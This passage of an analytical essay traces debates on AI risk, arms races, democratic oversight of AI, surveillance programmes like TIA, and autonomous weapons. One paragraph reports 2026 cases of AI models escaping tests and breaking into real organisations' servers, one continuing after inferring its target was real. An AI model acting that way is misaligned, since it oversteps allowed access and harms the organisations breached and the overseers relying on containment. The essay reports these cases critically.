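Brown and Duguid were also too relaxed about machines. They thought computer science was almost as far as ever from matching the language, learning and common sense of a five-year-old, and cited a survey at a robotics conference in 2000 that rated the chance of robots replacing humans at zero on a scale of zero to five. They offered the lack of those abilities as a reason not to worry, but computers can now learn and hold long conversations, though that does not show that they will replace anyone.

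They did acknowledge that a warning can be valuable even if it turns out to be wrong. If Joy frightened people into acting, they argued, the disaster might not happen, and he would have been right to speak up.

### Who are "we"?

The hardest objection to relinquishment was political. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) complained that Joy kept writing that "we" must give up these technologies, as if humanity could make decisions together. If it could, he argued, it could end world hunger or make every country a liberal democracy much more easily than it could give up these technologies. He suggested that anyone who believed in relinquishment try it first on nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses.

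Yudkowsky distinguished AI and nanotechnology from technologies such as cloning. If most countries reject cloning, it may stay rare and expensive, and a few secret clones will not transform the world. But he thought a single superintelligence could, so a ban on building one would have to work everywhere and permanently. As computers improved, AI would come within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then of smaller groups, and finally of "a lone hacker in a basement". A ban would also stop researchers from discussing safety openly, and leave the lead to those least likely to care about safety.

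Yudkowsky (2001) had put numbers on this a few weeks earlier in *Re: Keeping AI at bay*, an e-mail to someone who agreed with Joy. He compared a fixed 20 percent risk of catastrophe with a gamble that offered a 1 percent chance of no risk and a 99 percent chance of a 60 percent risk, or 59.4 percent overall. He thought Joy's supporters would choose the gamble because they could not bear to accept any risk of extinction.

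The arithmetic is correct, but the answer depends on the numbers he chose. With his figures for the risks, relinquishment is the better gamble only if it has more than a two-thirds chance of working. If a failed ban left the world facing a 25 percent risk instead of 60 percent, a one-in-five chance of success would be enough. So a supporter of relinquishment has to show that failure would not make things much worse. His correspondent had also asked to wait "until we're ready", which is more modest than a permanent ban.

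Yudkowsky thought waiting would make matters worse. Faster computers make it easier to build an AI, because brute force can replace some of the understanding, but they don't make it easier to work out how to keep the AI benevolent. He believed that in 2001 only brilliant researchers had any hope of building an intelligent machine, and that they were also the people most likely to solve the safety problem. With enough computing power, any good programmer might build one without knowing how to make it safe. His argument for starting early is clever, but it assumes that safety researchers would not use the extra years well.

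### Choosing what comes first

Yudkowsky's alternative to relinquishment was selective support, which means choosing the technology you want and helping to develop it. He wanted Friendly AI, his name for AI designed to remain benevolent as it improves itself. His employer, the Singularity Institute, started its own project and tried to persuade others to adopt its ideas. Selective support has a practical advantage over a ban because it can begin at once with one donor paying for one researcher, while a ban does nothing until nearly everyone joins.

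Bostrom, who had discussed these questions with Joy, proposed a broader approach called differential technological development, which meant slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. He agreed that probably nobody could stop a technology with large commercial potential, but thought people could still influence the order in which technologies arrived. In biology, that meant developing vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors before new biological weapons.

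Sorting technologies this way is hard because many of them help attackers and defenders equally. Bostrom considered such advances neutral unless a country "we identify as responsible" made them, in which case he welcomed them because they increased its lead over potential enemies. But every government considers itself responsible. Many military AI technologies have this dual use, such as software that finds missile launchers, which can serve a defender or help prepare a first strike.

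Both men wanted superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology. Bostrom reasoned that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence sooner or later, and that getting it early would reduce other risks. A superintelligence could advise on policy. It could also speed up work on defences, shortening the period in which people could build destructive replicators but not stop them. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

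This is an argument about order, and it is easy to mistake for an argument about speed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that superintelligence has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Nanotechnology has a 30 percent chance if it comes first, but only 5 percent if a safe superintelligence is there to help. In the last row, the builders hurry and make more mistakes:

| What happens | Risk from superintelligence | Risk from nanotechnology | Total risk |
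|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology first | 20% | 30% | 44% |
| Superintelligence first, without hurrying | 20% | 5% | 24% |
| Superintelligence first, in a hurry | 45% | 5% | 48% |

Building superintelligence first nearly halves the total risk, but rushing to do so more than cancels that reduction. With these numbers, rushing is worthwhile only if the risk from superintelligence stays below about 41 percent.

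The case for hurrying also depends on another danger being near. Bostrom ranked badly programmed superintelligence three places below the misuse of nanotechnology on his list of likely causes of extinction. But AI has since advanced so much further than nanotechnology that superintelligence now looks likely to come first even if nobody hurries it. Engineered viruses, also on his list, are still a reason to want a superintelligence's help soon.

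### Force as a last resort

Bostrom accepted attacking a country that refused regulation only as a last resort in an extreme case. In his scenario, a leading laboratory had just built an assembler, plans for dangerous replicators were already on the internet, other laboratories were close behind, and nobody had a defence. Countries would have to agree to limit the use of assemblers for a time and let others monitor them. Those that refused would face persuasion and pressure before anyone used force.

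He thought that going ahead without regulation should itself count as an act of aggression, worse than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. He argued that an attack to stop a country from doing so should be no larger than necessary, and that the attackers might owe compensation to its people, most of whom would have done nothing wrong. He wanted the public to discuss all this early, because democracies rarely act before they have seen a disaster, and in this case there might be no chance to act after the first one.

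He assumed that the attackers knew who was building what and how dangerous it was. His conclusion would be hard to avoid if the facts were as he described them, but intelligence about weapons programmes is seldom that good, as the United States and Britain showed when they invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that did not exist. The case for attacking is weaker still if the country that refuses has nuclear weapons, because the attack might cause the next danger on his list.

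Bostrom's example was nanotechnology, and he did not propose attacking anyone over AI. But someone who believes a badly built superintelligence could kill everyone can make the same argument almost word for word.

### Everyone thinks they are the safe builder

People who favor building the machine first argue that somebody will build it whatever anyone decides. Some builders are more careful than others, so they think it is better for a careful one to win. Since they believe they are careful, they conclude that they should hurry.

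The last step is the problem, because every competitor can take it. Yudkowsky himself made this point about regulation, writing that the principle "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" stops working as soon as someone else tries it.

Suppose countries A and B are both trying to build a superintelligence. Each thinks its own machine would have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's a 40 percent chance. A will then accept almost any shortcut that keeps its own risk under 40 percent, since losing would be worse, and B will reason the same way. If both cut corners until their risk reaches 35 percent, each still believes it is protecting the world. But if both were in fact careful at first, the race has raised the risk from 10 percent to 35 percent, whoever wins. This can happen even if neither country is greedy or wants conquest, because each expects the other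 to be less careful.

The atomic bomb is again the obvious precedent. The physicists at Los Alamos were trying to build it first, and it is hard to blame them for joining, given what Hitler would have done with a bomb. But Germany never came close to building one, and the American lead lasted only four years.

People who want to build first could answer that superintelligence would be different, because the first one could prevent others from being built. Yudkowsky expected a Friendly AI to become something like an operating system for the solar system, leaving people free but stopping anyone from building a dangerous rival. The first builder's lead would then not run out, but competitors would have a much stronger reason to panic, since whoever came second would never get another chance.

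A better answer is that it need not matter much who builds the AI. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that would correct its programmers' prejudices and give their opinions no special weight, rather than obey them. His answer to the question of who he was to decide what counted as friendly was "Absolutely nobody!" If rivals believed an AI would work this way, they would have far less reason to fear losing the race to build it. But they would have to take it on trust, because Yudkowsky doubted that any outside test could prove an AI was Friendly.

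Builders can also share their safety methods. Yudkowsky published his and urged other projects to use them. He expected safety to take less than a tenth as much programming work as the rest of the AI. If he was right, a careful project has little need to cut corners, and its work does some good even if another project finishes first. Sharing methods is the most attractive part of selective support.

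The remaining answer is that the race will happen anyway, so a careful builder who stays out only makes the average competitor less careful. This is sometimes true, but it fails if the newcomer attracts money and talent to the race or frightens the others into going faster. OpenAI began in 2015 partly because its founders did not want Google to control the most powerful AI. Some of its staff left and founded Anthropic in 2021, hoping to put more emphasis on safety. Each company may well have been sincere, but the race ended up with three leading competitors when it might have had one.

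None of the three has a clean record. Senioractu's *L'IA pourrait nous tuer, dit un lanceur d'alerte*, a French opinion column from 2026, lists cases from that year in which AI systems broke into other organisations' computers. OpenAI models escaped from a test and entered the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic's Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations during supposedly simulated security tests, and one model continued after inferring that its target was probably real. Google acknowledged that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems only when the Wall Street Journal asked. Meta had a similar case. No Chinese company had reported one, though the columnist notes that this doesn't mean there were none. The list cannot show which company is safest, because it depends on what each company admits, but it does make it harder for any of them to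 claim to be the obvious exception.

### McGinnis and the worst states

McGinnis (2010), a law professor at Northwestern University, applied the argument to war in the law review article *Accelerating AI*. He argued that regulating AI research would empower "the worst nations on earth". Armies depend on computing power, so no treaty would persuade hostile governments to stop. The world had failed to keep nuclear weapons out of North Korea, and those take a large industrial effort to build, whereas people could do AI research in a garage. He also thought Joy's oath would not help, because many scientists would refuse it, governments would not let others keep it, and nobody could predict which discoveries would lead to dangerous AI.

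McGinnis wanted the US government to fund Friendly AI. Officials did not know enough to write rules for it or even to define a prize, so panels of scientists would choose projects, as they do for medical research. The programme would start small and grow if it worked. McGinnis went further than Yudkowsky, who had not asked for government support. He also expected a friendly AI to help governments judge other new technologies before they caused harm.

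He was also enthusiastic about military robots. He thought they would make armies less vulnerable to chemical and biological weapons, and that a country with no soldiers to protect could use stun guns more often. They would also favour the United States, which he regarded as the best available guardian of world peace. He accepted that military competition might eventually create pressure to use human-level AI in weapons, but thought advanced industrial countries, and the United States in particular, could "be better trusted than other nations" to handle the danger.

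The grant programme was a sensible idea and would have been cheap. The argument about the worst states is less convincing, because its conclusion depends on who is making it. A Chinese or Russian professor could make nearly the same argument by swapping the countries' names. McGinnis may be right to warn that hostile states would have more incentive to develop AI if the United States gave it up, but an American robot army would give them an incentive too. Advanced AI is also no longer developed in garages, which weakens his claim that nobody could enforce a limit.

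### Where Joy, Yudkowsky and Bostrom ended up

Joy kept worrying but stopped campaigning for relinquishment. When he left Sun in 2003, Wired's *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* reported that he was planning a technological utopia but still feared a "techno-apocalypse". He became a clean-technology investor. Singularity Weblog's *Bill Joy At TED* summarizes a later talk as a call to proceed with caution, since people cannot pick the future but can steer it. That is closer to Bostrom's position than to Joy's in 2000. In an interview quoted in Afflictor's *The City Becomes A Simulation Of Itself*, the journalist Steven Levy asked Joy whether AI threatened humanity, and Joy pointed to genetics as the really dangerous technology.

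Bostrom changed his position less. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he still supported differential technological development but put much more weight on learning to control a superintelligent machine before anyone built one, and he wanted its developers to cooperate. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he was still unwilling to wait indefinitely. Judging by the interests of people already alive, who will otherwise die of age and disease, he often found it best to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

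Yudkowsky changed sides after coming to believe that nobody knew how to make a superintelligence safe or was about to find out, which left no careful builder to support. In *Time* magazine in 2023, he called for a worldwide halt to the training of the most powerful AI systems, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted countries to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike, even at the risk of war. In 2001 he had mocked Joy for supposing that humanity could make such a decision together. His new proposal also depends on a collective decision, and would enforce it much as Bostrom had suggested for nanotechnology. Its one advantage over Joy's proposal is that a data centre is much easier to find than a lone hacker.

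## The demand for democratic control of powerful AI

While Joy, Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued mainly about which machines to build and in what order, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was more interested in who would own them. In May 2003 he sent a critique of Yudkowsky's Friendly AI work to SL4 and another mailing list. He expected governments and companies to build the most powerful AIs for their own benefit, and thought only an organised public could stop them. One of his fears was that a government would build a superintelligence to win wars.

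### Hibbard's argument

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) predicted that the most powerful AIs would run on computers costing $5 billion, a million times the price of the machine on a researcher's desk. He expected that only wealthy organisations could afford them and that whoever paid for an AI would choose its aims.

Hibbard assumed that an intelligent machine would learn by reinforcement, trying things and repeating whatever earned a reward. A company would reward it for profits, and a government would reward it for increasing political and military power. In a later message, he added that AIs that valued military victory might kill a lot of people.

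He accepted that the ideas behind AI would come from individual researchers, many of them well-meaning, but he didn't think their good intentions would protect anyone. Researchers publish their ideas, sell them or work for hire, so the ideas would still reach wealthy organisations. A government might also seize the research and forbid the researchers to publish it, as he believed the United States had done with cryptography in the 1970s.

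He thought the Singularity Institute's guidelines for Friendly AI offered little protection, because they relied on words such as "valid" and "good" without defining them exactly. A company could define the words to suit itself and still claim to have followed the guidelines. The criticism was fair, and Yudkowsky conceded that his theory was incomplete.

Hibbard wanted a mass movement like those for consumer protection and the environment, strong enough to make Congress create an agency that would monitor AI projects and enforce rules. Designers would have to convince its inspectors that their machines were safe, as the builders of nuclear power stations do. He admitted that this would be difficult, but he put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation close to 1, though he offered no calculation to support that estimate.

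Hibbard was right about the money, since the leading AI companies now depend on data centres that cost many billions of dollars. His view of government is harder to accept. He saw the government as both a builder that wants military power and the regulator that protects the public from such builders, and he thought voters could keep it honest. Yet when he imagined a federal project to build safe AI, his model was the Manhattan Project, which the government hid from voters and nearly all of Congress.

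### What happened to cryptography

Hibbard overstated what the government had done to cryptography, the science of codes. Until the mid-1970s, the field was largely the business of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Then university researchers, including Martin Hellman at Stanford, began publishing strong methods of their own. In July 1977 an NSA employee wrote to the engineering institute that published Hellman's papers, warning that the institute might be breaking arms export law.

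At a conference that October, Hellman presented his students' work while they stood on stage with him, because Stanford's lawyer thought a professor could cope with a long court case better than a student (Corrigan-Gibbs 2014). Nobody prosecuted Hellman or the students.

The government did silence some inventors for a while. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, recounts that George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, tried to patent an encryption device. The Patent Office ordered him to keep it secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order about a voice scrambler. Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021) quotes the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, as saying he chose to "err on the side of national security" when he requested the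 scrambler order. Both orders caused an uproar, and officials lifted them in 1978.

Inman then sought a law to restrict research on cryptography, but it had no chance in Congress. He settled for a system in which authors could voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. By 1982 the agency had handled about 46 papers and had resolved its concerns about two of them with their authors.

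The NSA also acted more quietly, reviewing applications for research grants and persuading IBM to shorten the secret key in a national encryption standard from 64 bits to 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so this made the code 256 times easier to break by trial and error. The agency had asked for 48 bits, which would have made it more than 65,000 times easier. Hellman campaigned unsuccessfully for a stronger standard. In 1979 Inman publicly denied that the NSA had tampered with the standard, but documents declassified decades later showed that his denial was misleading at best.

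Hellman thought researchers could win as long as the debate took place in public, and they did win the dispute over the right to publish. Publicity was much less effective against an agency that worked through grants and technical standards and denied what it was doing. This gives some support to Hibbard's fear of powerful institutions, but not to his claim that the government had seized the research.

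### Yudkowsky's case against regulators

Two years earlier, Yudkowsky had explained in *Creating Friendly AI* why he did not want Congress involved. He trusted the brightest researchers to lead the field and to understand safety best, so he thought a review board could help only if at least one leading project knew less than the board did. Even then, the board might do more harm than good by imposing its ideas on all the other projects.

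Yudkowsky also thought politicians would choose rules that sounded good. Nearly every proposal he had heard was for an unbreakable restraint like the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, under which a robot may not harm a human being. He thought this treated an AI as a rebellious servant who had to be restrained. In his view, the builders had already failed if their AI stopped wanting to be friendly. He feared that lawmakers would mistake features his own design needed, such as the AI's ability to change itself, for loopholes and forbid them.

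Good rules would be hard to enforce too. An inspector can check whether a self-copying machine encrypts its blueprint, as one set of nanotechnology guidelines recommended, but would find it much harder to check whether programmers have been honest with themselves about why they want an AI to behave a certain way. Yudkowsky compared such a rule to a law requiring modular code, which is divided into self-contained parts. Programmers who understood the idea would try to follow it anyway, and the rest would write code that only looked modular. He preferred informal pressure from people who could judge a project as a whole.

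Yudkowsky replied to Hibbard's critique within a day, saying that it dealt with the wrong danger. Few people want to destroy the world on purpose, he wrote, but they might do it by accident. He argued that a government that tried to build an AI devoted to military power would not end up ruling the world, because anyone with such a crude idea of how to build a mind would get the design wrong. People who fought over which values to give the AI were "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide", since it would not do what its builders thought they had told it to do.

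He was not worried about people who did know how to build an AI safely. He thought that finding a fair way to represent all of humanity was easy compared with making an AI hold any particular values. He found it hard to believe that anyone who had learned to do this would use the skill for something "so small and mean" as personal power.

The point about accidents is strong. A public vote on an AI's values achieves nothing if nobody knows how to instil them. But Yudkowsky's confidence in the people who might know how is much harder to share. Oppenheimer and his colleagues understood nuclear physics as well as anyone alive, and they built the atomic bomb for the US Army.

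Yudkowsky's trust in the leading projects is also a problem if brute force can replace understanding, as he warned, because the richest project could then beat the one with the best researchers. He had acknowledged this possibility in 2001, when he wrote that safety would in that case depend on how widely AI researchers accepted a workable theory. Leaving safety to the best researchers makes sense only while money cannot replace them, and Hibbard expected money to decide who built the most powerful machines.

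Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name a single enforceable regulation that would help, and Hibbard sent the list a draft of one. By then they were also arguing about democracy itself. Yudkowsky, who thought Congress could not understand how little it knew, wrote, "There is no divine right of democracy." Samantha Atkins, another member of the list, did not want to trust the judgement of people who could not find Iraq on a map. Hibbard called this contempt for ordinary people. In the message with his draft, he argued that anyone who respected people enough to want them safe should also respect them enough to seek their consent.

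He pointed out that the government employed many clever people, including those who had worked on the atomic bomb. This answers Atkins well, since voters do not have to inspect nuclear reactors themselves, but it only partly answers Yudkowsky, because even a brilliant inspector needs to know how to tell whether an AI is safe.

### Fast and slow takeoff

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who took part in the discussion, thought the two sides were imagining different events. In a message Hibbard quoted, he distinguished people who expected a hard takeoff from those who expected a soft one. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a hard takeoff, an AI improves itself so fast that governments have no time to intervene. In a soft takeoff, AI advances gradually enough for regulators to inspect it and correct mistakes. Goertzel expected something in between,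 which he did not find very reassuring.

Hibbard thought real machine intelligence was probably decades away. He expected it to take years or decades more to far outstrip people, because machines would need a lot of experience to develop good judgement. He doubted that anyone could keep the first intelligent machines secret for long in a country with so many whistle-blowers. Yudkowsky was concerned with AIs that could rapidly improve themselves. If a program had large social effects but could not do that, he was willing to treat it as "ordinary politics".

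Disagreement about how fast AI would advance explains much of the quarrel, but not all of it. Even in a slow takeoff, a regulator might approve a dangerous AI because nobody knows how to test it. Who owns the AI still matters in a fast takeoff, unless Yudkowsky was right that only good people could control it. So far AI has advanced over years, with governments watching, which is closer to what Hibbard expected. This has given the public time to act, though the last stage could still be fast.

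### Total Information Awareness

While Hibbard and Yudkowsky were arguing, Congress was deciding what to do about Total Information Awareness (TIA), a DARPA programme to find terrorists by searching data. TIA was military AI only in the broad sense, since it controlled no weapons and nobody expected it to become superintelligent. Yudkowsky could therefore have dismissed it as ordinary politics, but it is a much better test of Hibbard's hopes for public control.

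In January 2002, after the attacks of 11 September, DARPA created the office that ran Total Information Awareness (TIA) and put John Poindexter in charge. Poindexter was a retired admiral and former national security adviser. An appeals court had overturned his convictions over the Iran-Contra affair. TIA was based on the idea that people preparing an attack leave scattered traces, such as phone calls, flights and purchases, which look innocent until someone puts them together. Analysts would imagine an attack, work out what the attackers would have to do beforehand, and search for signs of those preparations.

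The Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs*, written for Congress in March 2003, describes 16 research efforts that could contribute to the system. One would let analysts search many databases together. Another would look for links between people, organisations, places and things. A third would recognise people at a distance by their faces or the way they walked, and several would translate foreign speech and text.

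A Pentagon official said that TIA would cost $10 million in 2003. That amount covered only joining the parts together, and the whole office had requested $137.5 million. Outsiders could discover the difference because DARPA's budget was public.

DARPA did not plan to operate the system itself. The Department of Defense's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) assured members that tests used only invented data or intelligence that the government already held legally. But an assistant secretary of defence told Congress that he expected civilian law enforcement agencies to take over the finished system, so the police might end up using a military-built system on Americans.

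Critics feared that the government would search the records of people it had no reason to suspect, and that the searches would produce false alarms. In an illustration by the Congressional Research Service, a program searches a million records that include those of 5,000 terrorists. It identifies 30 percent of the terrorists and wrongly flags 30 percent of everyone else, so investigators have to check about 199 innocent people for each terrorist they find.

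That illustration is unfair to TIA, because a program with those two rates would be useless. Picking 30 percent of the records at random would work just as well. The other rows below use invented rates for a much better program:

| Records searched | Terrorists among them | Terrorists caught | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per terrorist caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million (Congressional Research Service) | 5,000 | 1,500 (30%) | 298,500 (30%) | 199 |
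| 1 million | 500 | 450 (90%) | 9,995 (1%) | 22 |
| 290 million | 500 | 450 (90%) | 2.9 million (1%) | About 6,400 |
| 290 million, with two independent checks | 500 | 405 (81%) | 29,000 (0.01%) | About 72 |

The third row covers roughly the whole American population in 2003. Even a very accurate program would flag millions of innocent people, because terrorists are so rare. DARPA replied that it would identify suspects only after several kinds of check. The last row shows that this would help a great deal, but the checks have to be independent, because checks that all rely on the same faulty record will repeat the same mistake.

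### How Congress stopped it, and what continued

In January 2003 Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, proposed an amendment to limit TIA. Nextgov's *Senate votes to block TIA system* (2003) reported that the Senate approved it by voice vote on 23 January, and McCullagh's *Senate limits Pentagon ‘data-mining’* reported that nobody objected. The version that became law in February gave the administration 90 days to explain TIA's costs, likely effectiveness and effects on privacy, or lose the program's funding. It also required specific approval from Congress before anyone could deploy the system against Americans.

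Research continued in the meantime. The Pentagon set up two boards to oversee TIA, one of its own senior officials and the other of outside experts. Wyden still thought Congress needed to watch the programme. In May he announced that he would object to considering any bill that weakened the new law (*Intelligence Authorization*, Congressional Record, 2003).

The Pentagon delivered its explanation on 20 May, eleven days after Hibbard's critique. The Pentagon promised to protect privacy and renamed the programme Terrorism Information Awareness, because some people had taken the old name to mean that the government wanted files on its citizens. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, replied that the programme had not changed. The American Conservative Union also opposed the programme, so the Pentagon faced critics on both the left and the right.

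In July the Senate voted unanimously to deny TIA funding. InternetNews' *Senate Moves to Kill TIA Funding* quotes the White House's objection that this would take away "an important potential tool in the war on terrorism". The same month, two senators publicised FutureMAP, another project in Poindexter's office, which would have let people trade bets on events such as terrorist attacks. The Pentagon cancelled it the next day, and Poindexter soon resigned. At the end of September, Congress closed the office and eliminated most of TIA's funding.

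In November 2002, Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, had asked the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General to examine TIA. Its report, *Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003), came out in December, ten weeks after the funding ended and too late to affect the vote. The auditors did not conclude that anyone had violated privacy, but they criticised DARPA for failing to assess the risk. DARPA had considered privacy in everyday use somebody else's responsibility. The auditors warned that this could leave the Pentagon with expensive tools it could not use.

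This was a considerable success for the kind of public control Hibbard wanted. Senators did not have to understand pattern recognition to ask whose records a program would search and what would happen if the program made a mistake. Campaigners knew enough to object, and Congress controlled its funding. But Americans were defending their own privacy, which may be a much stronger motive than concern about what a military program does to foreigners. Wyden's amendment exempted military operations overseas and foreign intelligence about people who were not Americans.

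Congress also let some of the work continue. DARPA kept four research projects for foreign intelligence, three of them originally part of TIA. Congress separately funded tools for "counterterrorism foreign intelligence", described in a classified annex to the budget. The text reproduced by beSpacific restricted these tools to lawful military operations abroad and to foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or against non-US citizens.

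In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that parts of TIA had moved to a research office at the NSA under new names. The system that joined the parts was now called "Basketball". When Wyden asked about the surviving projects at a public hearing that February, General Michael Hayden, a former head of the NSA, said he would rather answer in a closed session. Congress had authorised the tools and could still stop funding them, but the members who knew most about them could not tell the public. A campaign against TIA's successors would have been very hard to organise without the kind of publicity that had brought down TIA.

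### LifeLog

DARPA cancelled LifeLog without a vote in Congress. The project came from the same office as CALO, the software assistant, and aimed to record nearly everything one person did. It would have combined e-mails, phone calls and purchases with what the user saw and heard, and software would have searched this record for habits and relationships. DARPA thought this could improve a person's memory and help computer assistants learn from experience. Privacy campaigners feared that the government would end up with the most complete file ever kept on a person.

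DARPA invited proposals in 2003 and dropped the project in early 2004, citing a change in priorities. Congress had just closed one of DARPA's offices over privacy, so the agency probably wanted to avoid a second privacy dispute, though it did not say so. Later that year it began planning ASSIST, a narrower project to record what soldiers saw and heard on patrol.

Public anger can make an agency restrain itself, which is quicker than passing a law but less reliable. Outsiders could read about LifeLog and object to it, but DARPA alone decided to end it and could have restarted it at any time.

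### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon wrote its own rules for autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons, but senior officials must approve most of them before development and again before use. The directive exempts some weapons from this review, including human-supervised defences like Phalanx that do not select human targets.

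The directive does not define "appropriate". The Pentagon's position is that the right amount of human judgement depends on the weapon and the situation, which is reasonable for a ship under missile attack. But this lets the organisation that wants the weapon decide what "appropriate" means. Hibbard disliked words such as "valid" in the Friendly AI guidelines for the same reason.

After minor changes in 2017, the Pentagon issued a fuller revision in January 2023. It kept the rule about human judgement, updated the list of officials who conduct reviews, and added the department's ethical principles for AI. The deputy secretary of defence can still waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

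Anyone can read the directive, though the public does not normally see the reviews. Later defence acts required the Pentagon to notify Congress of changes to the directive and to report on the autonomous weapons it approved. Congress can refuse to fund a weapon it knows about, but a defence secretary can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress.

### AI companies and the Pentagon

Companies now build the most advanced AI, so their staff and contracts have become another possible check on the armed forces. In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon identify objects in drone footage under Project Maven, the forerunner of the system that later helped choose targets in Iran. Several thousand Google employees signed a letter against the work. That June the company announced that it would not renew the contract, and it promised not to develop AI for weapons.

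The employees could see what their company was doing and could threaten to leave, so they had influence that most voters lacked. But they could stop only Google's part of the work. Other contractors, including Palantir, kept working on Maven, and Google dropped its promise in February 2025.

Anthropic supplied Claude to the Pentagon on terms that excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It considered current AI too unreliable to control such weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted permission for any lawful use, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same night and said that it contained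 similar limits.

The war with Iran began the next day, and American forces were still using Claude. A company can set terms of use, but it may not be able to see what its customer does on a classified network. The public sees even less, and even the findings on the Minab school strike remain unpublished.

Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Courts could therefore question how the government had punished a supplier, but they were not deciding whether autonomous weapons were a good idea.

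Hibbard had predicted that governments would want AI for military power and companies would want it for profit. The Pentagon largely behaved as he expected, but Anthropic risked a contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon still had a democratic argument, since voters elect the president who commands the armed forces but not the heads of AI companies.

Anthropic answered that the law had not kept up with the technology. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. That is very close to what people had feared from TIA. Congress could have settled both issues by law, but when the dispute began it had not banned autonomous weapons or stopped agencies from buying such records.

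## Did defence spending set states racing?

Gubrud, Joy and Sharkey all expected governments to react to each other's machines. Richardson assumed that reaction in his equations, but the historical record can show whether it happened. For military spending to start a race, a rival has to notice it, see it as a threat and spend more as a result, and the first country then has to respond. Similar weapons purchases in the same decade are not enough to show a race, because the countries may have had similar problems or the same supplier.

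### South Korea's sentry gun

In September 2005, the South Korean government announced plans for an armed robot with six or eight wheeled legs, which would run partly by remote control and partly on its own AI. According to DefenceTalk's *South Korea to Develop Combat Robot* (2005), officials wanted 33.4 billion won ($32.4 million) for it over six years. They announced the plans after a meeting of science ministers, along with a rise in research spending meant to promote new industries. The robot would have taken less than 0.1 percent of the government's research budget each year.

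The better-known SGR-A1, a sentry gun built by Samsung Techwin, followed in September 2006. It could spot intruders, sound an alarm and fire a machine gun or rubber bullets. The commerce minister, quoted in The New York Sun's *Armed Robots May Patrol Korean Border*, said it could replace soldiers in front-line units facing North Korea. Farivar (2006), in *South Korean "gun-toting sentries" to protect, serve*, reported that the government expected to buy 1,000 of them at $200,000 each. IEEE Spectrum noted that the robots might allow a large cut in the two years of compulsory military service for young South Korean men.

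The robot's job was to relieve human guards facing the threat of North Korean infantry, so South Korea was responding to a rival only in a loose sense. North Korea had no sentry robots for the South to match, and there is no public sign that it built any in reply. The Commerce Ministry, rather than the Defence Ministry, unveiled the gun, which suggests the government was also thinking of industry.

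According to StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2008), South Korea halted the plan after a year of tests because the sensors could not reliably detect people crossing the border. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) cites reports that the army tested the gun on the border in 2010 and later put several into service.

Outsiders could not tell how autonomous Samsung's robot gun was. The head of the Samsung team said in 2007 that a person "should" make the final decision to shoot, which implied that the robot was able to. Samsung insisted that a person had to approve every shot, but several other reports disagreed. The difference may be a few lines of software, which North Korean observers can't see by watching the gun. A rival may therefore notice a weapon without learning whether it can fire without human approval, which is what would make it alarming.

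Velez-Green argued that the SGR-A1 gun made war less likely, because it strengthened South Korea's defences without helping it to invade. The gun could not move, and its range was about 800 metres. The argument is convincing for the SGR-A1 but would not have applied to the walking robot announced the year before.

### The Israeli Harpy

Israel's Harpy, a drone that searches for radars and attacks them, was a much more advanced autonomous weapon. According to Shichor's *The U.S. Factor in Israel's Military Relations with China* (2005), Israel had reportedly sold China about a hundred by 1999 for $55 million to $70 million, or roughly $550,000 to $700,000 each.

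Israel sold Harpies to China because it exports weapons. It also reportedly sold a newer model to Taiwan, the most likely target of China's Harpies. China and Taiwan had their own reasons to fear each other, but when one manufacturer supplies both sides, their purchases can look like an arms race.

The United States learned about the sale in the 1990s and was unhappy but did not formally object. In 2002 the *Washington Times* reported that Harpies had appeared in a Chinese exercise opposite Taiwan. In 2004 a commission set up by Congress called them a significant threat to Taiwan's command centres and to American forces nearby, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Israel Seek to Cut Deal On China Arms Sales*.

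Then China sent Harpy parts back to Israel. The Israelis called it maintenance, but the Americans believed it was an upgrade, possibly including sensors that could find a radar after its crew had switched it off. FlightGlobal reported that the upgrade would also have added a radio link that let soldiers assign targets. This would have given people more control over the weapon. Washington was worried about how effective the Harpy would be and showed little interest in how autonomous it was.

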